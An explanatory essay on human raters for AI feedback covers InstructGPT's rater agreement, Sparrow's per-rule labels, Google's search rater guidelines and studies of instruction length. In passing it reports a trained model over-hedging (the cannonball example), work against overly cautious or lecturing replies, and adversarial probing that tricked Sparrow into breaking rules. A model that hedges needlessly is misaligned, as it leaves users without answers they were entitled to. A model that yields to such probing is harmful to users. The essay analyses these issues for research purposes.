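The researchers continued to coach raters after hiring them, through an onboarding process and a shared chat room where raters could ask about difficult cases. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) also mentions informal conversations and direct feedback on specific examples. The researchers kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with raters doing the work full-time. All 19 raters who answered a satisfaction survey agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do.

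### How far did the raters agree?

Raters who found the instructions clear still often disagreed about the answers. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. The researchers hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and did not use their labels for training. This group agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. By the rule of thumb for two-way choices, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55.

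The higher figure for unscreened raters is surprising. It suggests that people can reach this level of agreement without passing a screening test, but not that screening lowered agreement, because the two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty. We also can't tell from these figures how much the written definitions helped, since every group had them. Anthropic's 63% is lower, but it measures agreement between raters and researchers, on different conversations and models.

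To limit costs, most comparisons were labeled by just one contractor each. If a different rater would have made the opposite choice in about a quarter of them, there is no way to tell from those records which ones.

The researchers also tested whether their reward model had merely learned the habits of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of new raters with 69.6%. The small gap indicates that most of what the models had learned was common to the whole team. Both figures are also close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other.

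However, all five groups had passed the same screening and worked with the same researchers. If the whole team shared a mistake, the reward models could have predicted it in new raters as well as they predicted good judgment.

The researchers suspected that one of their own instructions had caused such a shared error. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting uncertainty. Raters may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to do the same. Adding more raters with the same instruction wouldn't correct this. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the trained model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the pumpkin's density, and only at the end mentioned that the cannonball might obliterate the pumpkin.

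### Raters who weren't the users

InstructGPT's raters mostly had to work out what a stranger wanted from the text of the request, whereas Anthropic's helpfulness raters wrote their own requests and so knew what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater's reading of a request could differ from what the user had intended. A later section compares ratings by users with ratings by other people.

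Some requests gave raters very little information about what the user wanted. One of the researchers' examples, modelled on real use, is just "start with where". Raters could skip a request if the task was very unclear, and were generally supposed to skip it if they lacked the necessary expertise. Skipping avoids some bad labels, but it probably also gives the reward model fewer examples of specialist questions, whose answers users may find hardest to judge for themselves.

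It could also be unclear whose wishes counted. Many of OpenAI's customers were building products for other people. The researchers gave the example of a customer who wants to maximize the time people spend on a platform, which those people may not want. Raters had no information about the product and couldn't take such conflicts into account.

For simplicity, the researchers aimed at the user's inferred intention. Even when the rater infers it correctly, satisfying that intention may not fully serve the user's informed interest. The person who asks about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets wants an answer, and the question isn't confusing. But the safest reply may be to ask which tablets they take, and the instructions mention asking for clarification only when a request is too confusing to follow.

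## What did Sparrow gain by asking about one rule at a time?

DeepMind's 23 rules for Sparrow were only a sentence or two each, and the researchers asked raters about them separately. Sparrow's low rater agreement came from a different task, in which raters simply picked the best reply, and many of those raters had never seen the rules. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, nonetheless groups Sparrow with projects that wrote "prescriptive" guidelines and still got low agreement.

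Sparrow therefore combined narrow questions with an open one. Its researchers also tested whether people agree more about specific harms than about harm in general, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had tested for the datasets described above.

### The rules and where they came from

Most of the rules about harm came from published taxonomies of harmful language. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice, and the researchers used Wikipedia's article on conspiracy theories as the basis for the rule about them. They wrote most of the helpfulness rules after watching an earlier version of the chatbot fail.

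| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| "Do not make statements which are threatening." | Taxonomies of harmful language |
| "Do not build a relationship to the user." | Research on the risks of chatbots that seem human |
| "Do not give specific legal advice; instead suggest asking a lawyer." | Research on misinformation, with wording from the legal expert |
| "The agent should not repeat itself unnecessarily." | Common failures of the earlier chatbot |

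Some rules had exceptions. The legal rule, for example, allowed general questions about the law. One rule covered any hateful or harassing language that the more specific rules on threats, insults and similar abuse might miss. The researchers left out doxing (publishing someone's private details) because they couldn't see how to turn it into a rule. They added the 23rd rule, which prohibited harm in general, only for their experiment. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes the set as preliminary and suggests a better one would need input from experts, users and affected groups.

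A rule like this can save the rater from having to judge whether a claim is true. The false reassurance in the long ibuprofen answer is believable enough to pass Sparrow's rule that statements should be plausible, and a rater with no medical training may miss it. But the same rater can see that the answer offers medical advice, which another rule forbids. The drawback is that this rule also forbids accurate medical advice.

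### Collecting the labels

The researchers gave people a rule and asked them to trick the model into breaking it, a task they called adversarial probing. Raters then judged whether the model had broken a particular rule in a conversation, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded the "unsure" ratings in the middle and reduced the rest to a yes or no.

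Assigning a rule gives researchers more control over which failures people look for. Anthropic's red-teamers chose their own targets, and some spent their time on alphabet soup. Assigning rules also let the Sparrow team limit how much unpleasant material raters saw. The team began with strict caps on the data collected for each kind of harm and collected more only if raters didn't report ill effects. In 12 of the 533 surveys completed after probing (2.3%), raters reported a worse effect on wellbeing than from similar tasks without harmful language. The team suspected that mixing harmful and harmless topics and letting people skip tasks had helped, but didn't test this.

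Asking about one rule at a time takes a lot of labels. The team collected 14,576 conversations through probing and about 27,500 rule ratings for training. Checking each conversation against all 23 rules would have taken about 335,000 ratings, so most conversations had no human label for most of the rules.

Raters were native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree. Before starting on real data, they worked through five to ten examples that the researchers had written. After each one, they saw the correct answer and why an expert would choose it. The researchers also planted examples whose answer should be clear to anyone who understood the task, and used data only from raters who got at least 75% of these right. This screens out people who misread the instructions or click at random. It reveals less about how raters handle borderline cases, because the researchers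 chose test examples with clear answers.

In the preference task, raters saw a conversation and several possible replies, usually four, and picked the best. Some replies quoted a web page as evidence. For some comparisons, raters first answered narrower questions, such as whether a reply was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. DeepMind explains that it asked these questions instead of asking about correctness because even experts find it difficult to check whether Sparrow's answers are correct. Neither question directly measures whether an answer is true, which is what matters to the user.

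### Adding the scores together

The researchers trained separate models on Sparrow's two kinds of label. The preference model learned from raters' choices in the usual way. The rule model took a conversation and the text of one rule as input, and estimated whether the chatbot had followed the rule. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it was given the rule that the rater had applied.

Separate labels help when a reply is good in one way and bad in another. In Anthropic's pet example, a rater choosing between the Cody reply and an unhelpful one has to judge both the sound advice and the invented son with a single choice. Under Sparrow's design, raters could pick the Cody reply as the best available, and the rule model could still lower its score for pretending to have a human life.

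When training Sparrow, the researchers combined the scores like this:

$$R = R_{\text{preference}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule } i} - \text{penalties}$$

Here n is the number of rules, and the penalties discourage long or badly formatted replies. The researchers first rescaled the preference and rule scores, because the two kinds of model produce numbers in different ranges.

Because the formula adds the scores, a high preference score can make up for a broken rule. InstructGPT's final evaluators couldn't make that trade in high-stakes fields such as medicine. The formula also doesn't rank the rules, so a threat and a needless repetition go into the same average. A designer could give some rules more weight without collecting new labels. Raters for LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot, also judged many safety objectives, but the researchers merged them into one measure. *LaMDA*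 (2022) describes this as a key limitation of its results because it left little room to separate or reweight the objectives.

People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule after it was trained succeeded 8% of the time. According to DeepMind, they succeeded about three times as often with the original model. That improvement reflects the whole training method. To find out how much of it came from asking about one rule at a time, the team would have needed to train a second chatbot on labels for harm in general.

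### Specific harms against harm in general

The experiment compared the two kinds of question more directly, using 1,078 conversations from adversarial probing, in which people had tried to provoke either a specific harm or harm in general. Two raters for each rule then judged the conversations again. For the general rule, they judged whether the chatbot had made statements that "could be considered harmful". For the specific rules, the researchers combined the raters' judgments to determine whether the chatbot had broken any of the rules about harm.

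Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the combined verdict and 0.37 for the general rule, so asking about specific harms produced more consistent labels. Both values are below the search textbook's threshold of 0.67.

It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from clearer questions. Combining many judgments should have lowered agreement under the specific rules, since one mistaken "yes" is enough to change the verdict. But a list of specific rules may also lead raters to record more violations overall. If violations were rare under the general rule, this alone could have raised alpha, which is sensitive to lopsided labels.

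Specific questions should help because they leave less to the rater's judgment. Suppose the chatbot says it feels lonely. A rater asked about harm in general has to decide whether this hurts anyone, and reasonable people will differ. If the question is whether the chatbot claimed to have feelings, the rater only has to notice that it did, because the designers have already decided that such claims are unacceptable.

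*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) offers a way to sort these disagreements, with examples from language models acting as raters. Some disagreements are failures to do the task, such as judging the user's request when the question was about the reply. Others arise because the policy is ambiguous. For example, it might not specify whether a reply is safe if it refuses to give dangerous information but explains how to search for it. Others arise because raters hold different values, for instance about sexual content. A specific rule can remove much of the ambiguity, and a single short question is harder to misread. But where values differ, the rule mostly shifts the decision from the raters to whoever wrote the rule, so higher agreement is not evidence that the decision was a good one.

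A narrow question also doesn't guarantee high agreement. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several languages, showed people an item and the relevant safety rule and asked whether the item broke it. Their answers matched the labels a language model had generated for the dataset 88.1% of the time for simple requests but only 72.6% of the time for replies.

Separating tasks may help even without new rules. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after crowdworkers stopped judging safety and ranking replies in a single step.

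### Learning from the labels

More consistent labels should be easier for a model to learn from. The Sparrow researchers tested this by training classifiers to detect violations. A classifier that received the text of a specific rule reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for one trained on the general harm question.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows how many violations a classifier catches, and how many false alarms it raises, as the threshold for flagging a conversation changes. The area under it is the probability that, in a random pair of conversations where one broke a rule and the other didn't, the classifier gives the one that broke the rule a higher violation score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. In 100 such pairs, the general classifier would put about 23 in the wrong order and the rule-based one about 15.

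AUC is a better measure than accuracy when violations are uncommon. In the training data for Sparrow's rule model, raters found a violation in 8% of their ratings for the legal advice rule. A classifier that always answered "no violation" would be right on 92% of those ratings, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it never distinguishes one conversation from another.

The test treated the raters' own labels as the correct answers, so the higher AUC means the classifier predicted raters' judgments better, including any mistakes they shared.

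Because the classifier takes the rule as input, only a small change is needed to have an existing language model apply the rule instead, without training on thousands of human labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* takes this approach to safety training. One of its rules prohibits judgmental refusals, and a language model does the grading with only a small amount of human data. The method is partly a response to imprecise instructions to human raters, which can produce a model that is overly cautious or lectures its users.

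### Harms and judgments that the rules left out

When people probed for harm in general, at least 19 of their conversations exposed harms that no specific rule covered. That is a small number, but if the researchers had asked only about specific rules, they would have had no label that marked these conversations as harmful. Raters answer a broad question less consistently, but it lets them report problems that the designers hadn't thought of.

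The people looking for general harm were also given the list of specific rules, so the experiment is a poor test of short instructions against long ones. It is better evidence about the form of the question. Once designers have a list of concerns, they will probably get more consistent labels by asking about each one than by showing raters the list and asking for an overall verdict.

Agreement on the general harm rule was middling compared with the other rules, and raters agreed poorly on some of the subtler specific rules. One of these prohibited microaggressions, which the researchers defined as statements that "in subtle ways communicate some sort of bias against historically marginalised groups". The rule covers a single topic, but a rater still has to decide what a remark implies. The researchers thought better instructions, more training or letting raters debate the case might improve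 agreement. But 81% of Sparrow's participants were white, and all lived in the UK, so some kinds of bias may have been unfamiliar to most of them.

The experiment didn't cover helpfulness. Sparrow had rules against straying off topic and ignoring the user's question, but a reply can follow all of them and still be much less useful than another. The researchers relied on the open preference question for that overall judgment. When raters chose the best of three replies, they agreed 67% of the time, excluding ties, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Alpha was 0.44. These raters had completed the tutorials and passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. The researchers still considered the labels useful because earlier projects had improved models by training on preference data with similarly low agreement.

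## How did Google write down what searchers need?

DeepMind used an open question to measure the overall usefulness of Sparrow's replies. Google has been trying since at least 2008 to write a definition of usefulness for the contractors who judge its search results. Its manual is commonly known as the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. The current edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025 and is 182 pages long. In a public overview, Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), the company said it had about 16,000 raters, who work for outside vendors and together speak more than 80 languages.

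Google's raters, like InstructGPT's, mostly judge results on behalf of a stranger. A rater sees a query, the language and country it came from, sometimes a map of the user's location, and one or more results. Google tells raters to represent the people of that place and to keep their own preferences, religious beliefs and political views out of the ratings. In Coyne's terms, the rater reports other people's needs. But raters rely on Google's account of those needs, since Google (2015) said the guidelines reflect "what Google thinks search users want".

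### From the query to a rating

Raters must first work out what the query could mean. Google recommends looking it up if necessary, but warns them not to rely on the top results of its own search engine. Those results may leave out some of the meanings, and raters who relied on them would be judging Google Search partly by its own output.

Google sorts the possible meanings by how many people would have them in mind. A *dominant* interpretation is what most users mean, and a *common* one is what many or some mean. *Minor* interpretations are rarer, and raters have to decide whether each is reasonable or unlikely. Almost nobody has a *no chance* interpretation in mind, such as an overheated pet for the query [hot dog]. (Google puts queries in square brackets to suggest a search box.)

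The rater then considers what the user wants to do. Someone who types [harvard] almost certainly means the university, but may want its homepage, directions to the campus or information on how to apply. A query's meaning can depend on where the user is. In Austin, Texas, [verbena] could mean a popular restaurant or a plant, while in Flint, Michigan, it means only the plant. The meaning can also change over time, as it did for [george bush] between 1994 and 2004.

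Because many people search for many different things, Google wants raters to lean towards treating an interpretation or intent as reasonable. But a page doesn't serve an intent just by containing the right words. For the query [is egg salad healthy], a recipe with no nutritional information doesn't count as serving even a minor intent, because the user didn't ask for a recipe, though they may want one next.

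Only then does the rater score the result, on a scale called Needs Met:

| Rating | When it applies | One of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The query clearly seeks one specific result, and this is it | Amazon's website for [amazon] |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for a dominant, common or reasonable minor interpretation or intent | NASA's page on Apollo 11 for [1969 moon landing] |
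| Moderately Meets | Helpful for one of those interpretations or intents | A 14-second video of a baby penguin for [emperor penguin] |
| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for one of those, or helpful for an unlikely minor one | A 2006 article about Britney Spears's divorce for [britney spears] |
| Fails to Meet | Fails the needs of all or almost all users | The Turkish city of Batman for [batman], searched from California |

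Raters can also choose points in between, such as "Highly Meets+". Google adds conditions that the short definitions don't mention. Before giving Fully Meets to a factual answer, the rater must check that it is accurate and matches expert consensus, where one exists. Informational results must also be accurate to get Highly Meets. If the user wants one particular fact, a page on the right subject that lacks the fact fails rather than getting Slightly Meets.

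### The scale applied to [mercury]

For [mercury], searched in the United States, Google lists the planet and the chemical element as common interpretations, an insurance company as a reasonable minor one, and a British wartime aircraft as an unlikely one. No meaning is dominant, so no result can get a Fully Meets rating. Google gives [ada] as another example. It could refer to the Americans with Disabilities Act, the American Dental Association or the American Diabetes Association, so none of their official homepages can get the rating.

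For the query "mercury", a clear, detailed page about the planet would get Highly Meets. The insurance company's website would too if it served customers very well, because the definition of that rating includes reasonable minor interpretations. An accurate page about the element that was a little hard to follow might get Moderately Meets, and a good page about the aircraft would get Slightly Meets. A page claiming that swallowing mercury is good for you would fail, even though it covers a common meaning of the query.

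The planet and the insurer can therefore get the same rating even though more people are looking for the planet. Google wants a page of results to serve different people, and this rule stops raters from marking down a result merely because it serves a smaller group. Raters also don't have to estimate what share of users want each thing. They still have to decide whether a meaning is reasonable or merely possible, and the same page can get Highly Meets or Slightly Meets depending on that decision. Google expanded its guidance on minor interpretations in January 2025, perhaps because raters were finding this decision hard.

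### A separate rating for the page

In many tasks, raters also judge the page's quality on a scale from Lowest to Highest, without considering the query. They work out the page's purpose and rate the page Lowest if that purpose is harmful or deceptive. Otherwise they consider how much effort, originality and skill went into the main content, who is responsible for it, and the reputation of the website and the author among independent sources. Google summarizes the qualities it wants as experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, or E-E-A-T.

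Rating page quality separately from Needs Met lets Google distinguish a bad page from a good page that doesn't answer the query. For [how many octaves on a guitar], one example result gives the number for a piano. The page gets a medium to high quality rating, but the result fails to meet the user's need because, as Google puts it, "useless is useless". Very low quality can also lower the Needs Met rating. An untrustworthy page about the symptoms of dehydration fails even though it is on the right topic.

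Google holds pages to its highest standards on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could damage people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. It suggests that raters ask whether a careful person would turn to experts to prevent harm, and whether most people would be happy just to ask their friends. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly belong in the category, how often to replace a toothbrush might, and how often to wash jeans doesn't.

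The question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets belongs there too. A rater with no medical training may not know whether a few days' use is "fine for everyone", but can find out whether the page comes from a respected hospital or from an anonymous site that sells supplements. Google has partly replaced a medical question with one about sources, which a layperson has some chance of answering. The substitute is imperfect, because respected sites make mistakes and an obscure author can be right.

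The substitute doesn't work well for chat assistants. When two answers come from the same model, neither has an author or a reputation to investigate. The rater can check each claim on a trustworthy site, but that takes longer than looking up a website's reputation, and the rater must do it again for the next answer.

### When Google overrules the searcher

Google doesn't always tell raters to favour what users probably want. When a query such as [breast] has both a pornographic and an ordinary meaning, raters must treat the ordinary one as dominant "even though some or many users may be looking for porn", so a pornographic result fails. Google explains elsewhere in the guidelines that porn is a very bad experience for many users who didn't ask for it, so presumably it considers showing it to them worse than disappointing the users who wanted it. The policy is reasonable, but a rater who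 reported honestly what people in their area meant by the query could break it.

Google sometimes puts the user's informed interest ahead of the literal request. For the query [who is hitler's daughter], a blog post naming Angela Merkel fails even though it matches the topic. Google suggests that a page confirming Hitler had no children would help more. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters similar guidance for a question that wrongly assumed Hillary Clinton had gone to jail.

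In other cases Google defers to the user. A medical page must reflect established medical consensus to get Highly Meets, unless the user is clearly seeking an alternative viewpoint. If somebody clearly wants a particular website, that website gets Fully Meets even if its quality is terrible, because "people are allowed to search for any website". With only a short question such as "how helpful is this result?", each rater would have had to settle these conflicts alone.

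### What Google does with the ratings

According to Google, no single rating can move a page up or down in its search results. Google mainly uses ratings in bulk to judge proposed changes to the search engine. To test a change, it assigns a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches to a group of raters. In a side-by-side experiment, raters see the results with and without the change, and say which set they prefer and why. This is close to a preference comparison, except that raters compare whole pages of results and give a reason.

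*Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in October 2023 about how Google uses the ratings. Google combines ratings of individual results into a figure for each query, and then into an "information satisfaction" score from 0 to 100 for the whole sample. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower this score by about half a point. If so, most proposed changes must move the score by much less, and Google needs raters who apply the same standard from one task to the next. This is a stronger reason for a long rulebook than most assistant developers have given for theirs.

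Google also tests changes in live experiments. It switches on a change for a small share of users, usually 0.1% or less at first, and compares them with a control group. It looks at what people click on, how long they take to click, how many searches they make and how often they give up. Its researchers interview users in different countries. Data scientists, engineers and product managers review the evidence before approving a launch.

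Rijo reports that, by Google's count, the company ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 16,871 live experiments in 2023, and launched 4,781 changes. Rater tests far outnumbered live experiments, so Google probably uses ratings to filter out ideas before they reach users. An error in the rulebook could then lead Google to drop a good idea before trying it on anyone, and no live experiment would detect the mistake.

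Testing a system and training it are less separate than Google's most frequent assurance suggests. The company also acknowledges that ratings help improve its systems by giving them examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Rijo adds that court records show that the ratings supply some of the data those systems learn from.

### How the rulebook changed

Google originally kept the guidelines confidential, but copies leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012. In 2013 it published a 43-page abridgement of the 161 pages that raters were then using, and in November 2015 it released a full edition of 160 pages. The 2025 edition is about 13% longer than the full 2013 version, so Google has mostly replaced material rather than added to it. In one such revision, Google simplified the Needs Met definitions, removed outdated and redundant examples, and added guidance on forums and short videos (Google, 2023).

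Some revisions followed changes in how people search. By 2015 people were making more searches on phones than on computers, and Google rewrote the guidelines because it wanted raters to recognize that people search differently when they carry the internet with them.

Google also paid increasing attention to whether users could trust a page. It added expertise, authoritativeness and trust to the guidelines in 2013 or 2014, and in July 2018 it rebuilt much of its language about quality around them. In July 2022 it redefined "Your Money or Your Life" around topics where inaccurate information could do significant harm. The current definition also covers elections and trust in public institutions. Google's basic concern with all of these topics is that a page can satisfy readers and still harm them.

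In December 2022, Google added first-hand experience to the list and made trust the most important item. Formal expertise had never been the only thing that counted. Google tells raters that a medical website may be the best source on treatment options, while someone who has had the treatment can offer emotional support and describe what to expect. In March 2024, Google told raters to treat significant factual errors as a sign that a page is untrustworthy.

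Google made its largest recent expansion of the guidelines, from 170 pages to 181, in January 2025 in response to text-generating AI. Raters must now give the lowest quality rating to a page if nearly all of its main content is copied, paraphrased or machine-generated with little effort, originality or added value. Google also states that using AI doesn't by itself determine the rating, which makes the rule easier to apply because raters often can't tell how a text was written but can check whether it adds anything to similar pages. The September 2025 edition has examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results, so search raters now do some of the same work as the people who judge chat assistants.

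Website owners also read the document that Google's raters use, looking for clues about how to rank well, although John Mueller of Google warned in May 2026 that it is "not a guide for search ranking", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Google encourages some of this interest. *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the company has added an explanation of how raters judge main content to its advice for website owners.

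Once the criteria are public, people can fake the signs of quality. The current edition warns about AI-generated articles with invented author profiles, which could fool a rater looking for evidence of expertise. Google has had to add more rules to deal with these profiles.

### A human check with a rulebook

In *The labor of search engine evaluation*, Meisner, Duffy and Ziewitz (2022) describe search raters as contingent workers who supply a "human check" on algorithms. They ask in their subtitle whether this work makes algorithms more human or humans more algorithmic.

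Google's instructions combine detailed rules with room for raters' own judgment. The company wants raters to draw on their experience as ordinary users in their own country, and it repeatedly asks them to use their judgment. It leaves some questions open, such as whether an image counts as pornographic, because the answer varies from place to place. *Search algorithms, hidden labour and information control* (Bilić, 2016) connects this local testing with Google's dominance of the global search market. The company relies on third parties to test how useful its search is in markets with different languages and cultures.

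But Nayak told the court that raters must also read the guidelines, "understand it, internalize it, and take a test on it". They have to turn off their ad blockers, even if they always browse with one, so that they see pages as people without blockers do. Many tasks also come with project-specific instructions, which raters should always follow. A rater who does all this is no longer a typical searcher, since most people who look up a recipe don't investigate the website's reputation. The extra care may bring ratings closer to the user's informed interest but make them a poorer record of how an ordinary visitor would react.

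In May 2019, a heading in Google's *General Guidelines* (2019) read "Raters Must Represent the User". By the December edition, Google had changed it to "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale". The newer requirement is more realistic, because a rater can't know what a particular user meant by [mercury] but can make a fair guess at the range of things people in their own country might mean.

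Google's raters can return a task if they lack the expertise for it, as InstructGPT's raters could. Google's examples include queries about the hormone cortisol and about Python programming. However, Google may ask raters to explain why they returned some tasks, depending on how many they return and what kind. Google has an obvious reason to discourage raters from returning everything difficult, but some might guess instead.

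### An audit and a training target

Suppose Google's rules lead raters to overrate every page with an author biography by two points out of 100, and the overall score is a simple average. If half of the results have biographies both before and after a proposed change, the error adds one point to each version's score and cancels out when Google compares them. If the change raises the share from 50% to 80%, the error favors the new version by 0.6 points, which is more than Nayak's estimate of what Wikipedia is worth.

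A constant error therefore does fairly little harm to an audit unless a change happens to exploit it. Search engineers propose changes one at a time, and reviewers can notice when live users didn't benefit. Assistant training finds exploitable errors automatically, because it pushes the assistant towards whatever the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT's excessive hedging may have arisen in this way.

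The contrast is one of degree, because Google's systems also learn from ratings and assistant developers also run tests. It matters more whether the tests are independent of the rulebook. If a company trains an assistant on one set of instructions and then has raters evaluate it with the same set, an error in the instructions will be rewarded in both training and evaluation. Live experiments are more independent, but they mostly reveal problems that users notice. Someone who reads the false claim that ibuprofen is safe with any blood pressure tablet may click once, stop searching and leave satisfied. Most of Google's live measures would count that as a success.

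Some of Google's rules would also need rewriting before raters could use them to judge an assistant's replies. A search engine can show a page about the planet Mercury alongside one about the insurance company, so it makes sense to rate both highly. An assistant usually gives a single reply. If it answered "mercury" with a perfect account of the insurer's policies, most people would have to ask again, so a rater should probably prefer a reply that covered the most likely meanings or asked which one the user meant.

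## Do more detailed instructions make raters agree?

Google relies on a 182-page manual to get thousands of raters to apply the same standard. Only a few experiments have tested whether longer instructions make raters agree more, and their results differ widely. In one, raters with detailed guidelines nearly always agreed, while raters without them agreed little more than chance would predict. In another, raters given five pages of guidelines agreed no more than raters given a single sentence.

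There appears to be no published study, even from 2025 or 2026, that gave matched groups of raters short and long instructions for the same pairs of assistant replies. The best evidence comes from experiments on tasks other than preference comparison: labeling tweets, sorting legal documents and outlining surgical instruments.

### A large gain on hate speech

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes that instructions can serve. Descriptive instructions invite raters to give their own opinions so that researchers can study the range of views. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to put their opinions aside and apply a single standard.

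To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK to three groups of 20. All three groups labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
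| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The one-sentence definition described hate speech as abusive and aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Raters still had to decide what counts as abusive, and they agreed with each other no more than the people who had simply given their opinions. The tweets that raters disagreed about also did not differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues took this as a sign that raters with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views, even when the question mentions criteria.

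The percentages and kappas imply that about four in five labels in each group were the same. Chance alone would therefore have produced similar agreement in all three groups, between 67% and 71%, so the imbalance in labels doesn't explain the gain.

The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary tweets. The researchers chose tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one, which left a lot of disagreement for the guidelines to remove. They note that raters can agree very well on clear-cut cases even with minimal guidelines. They also asked only the group with full guidelines to judge objectively and disregard their feelings, so some of the gain may have come from that request rather than from the guidelines' length.

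### Almost no gain on legal documents

In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's request. A senior lawyer decides what "relevant" means, and a team of reviewers applies that decision. A reviewer who disagrees with the senior lawyer is wrong, so detailed instructions seem ideal for this task.

*Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* (Webber, 2012) describes a test of this question using material from a public evaluation of legal search tools. The request was for documents about altering, destroying, keeping or shredding evidence. The short instructions were the one-sentence request itself. A senior lawyer wrote the detailed instructions, five pages of criteria and examples, after dozens of hours of discussing the topic with the teams whose tools were being evaluated.

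Two final-year high school students, working as interns, judged about 234 documents under each set of instructions. Half of the documents were relevant, and somebody had challenged the official labels of most of them. The kappa between the two students was 0.519 with the short instructions and 0.528 with the detailed ones. One student's agreement with the official labels rose from 0.454 to 0.555, while the other's fell from 0.710 to 0.637. None of these changes was statistically significant. The published version, *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012), reached the same conclusion.

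The experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The researchers planned a sample that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change in kappa of 0.23. They would almost certainly have noticed a gain of about 0.6, like the one on hate speech, but might well have missed a gain of 0.1. The students may also have known what the experiment was testing, because their first names in the slides match those of the two co-authors. If they did, their knowledge would more likely have favoured the detailed instructions, which the researchers expected to work better.

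Webber suggested two possible explanations. It may be impossible to put an idea of relevance fully into writing, or people may be unable to keep so many instructions in mind. If people can't remember five pages, a well-chosen single page might work better. If the senior lawyer's idea can't be written down, reviewers will need examples or feedback, however long the instructions are. Webber suggested that a person might convey relevance better to an algorithm through training examples than to another human through instructions. He cautioned that the result covered one topic, one set of instructions and two assessors.

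The choice of reviewers may have mattered more than the guidelines. Professional reviewers with legal training used the same guidelines in the official evaluation, and their kappa with the senior lawyer was 0.320. The students with the detailed guidelines got 0.555 and 0.637, on documents that were presumably harder. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two groups reviewed different sets of documents.

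Discussion also seemed to improve agreement more than the guidelines did. At the end, the students reviewed some of the documents again together. For the student who had agreed less with the official labels, kappa with those labels rose significantly, from 0.454 to about 0.67. The other student's agreement hardly changed overall. Webber warned that the first student may just have adopted the second's view.

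### Pictures helped where extra text did not

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, ran a much larger experiment. They asked 864 people to outline the medical instruments in images from keyhole surgery. Of these, 156 worked for four professional labeling companies and 708 were Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers wrote three versions of the instructions, and each person saw only one:

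- **Minimal text:** 168 words on seven slides, covering the most common cases.
- **Extended text:** 446 words on ten slides, with uncommon cases and written examples of what not to do.
- **Extended text with pictures:** 961 words on 16 slides, with annotated images of common and rare cases.

The researchers compared each outline with a high-quality reference outline, so this experiment measured accuracy, not agreement between raters. They used the Dice score, which is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the outlines don't overlap, which the researchers counted as a severe error.

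The extended text made no significant difference. Across the five suppliers of raters, severe errors rose by a median of 0.4%, and the typical Dice score stayed the same. Adding pictures reduced severe errors for every supplier, by between 13.6% and 52.3%. The odds of a severe error were 63% lower with pictures than with minimal text. The pictures helped mainly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. Once a rater had found an instrument, the pictures didn't significantly improve the outline.

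The professionals hadn't expected this. In a separate survey of 298 professionals, most wanted clients to spend more time on instructions, and they thought that both comprehensive text and pictures improved their work. The version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the extended text, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the pictures. But the earlier increase in text hadn't helped, so the extra words are unlikely to be responsible.

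Rädsch and colleagues also refused to answer questions about the content of the instructions while people were working, so their study tests the written instructions more cleanly than most real projects can. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both ran chat channels where raters could ask about difficult cases. Here too, the choice of rater had a larger effect than the instructions. With the same instructions, the odds of a severe error were 91% lower for professionals than for Mechanical Turk workers.

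### NVIDIA's figures before and after

NVIDIA has published agreement figures that are more directly relevant to assistants. In its HelpSteer datasets, contractors judge replies from language models. The researchers report agreement at several stages, using weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

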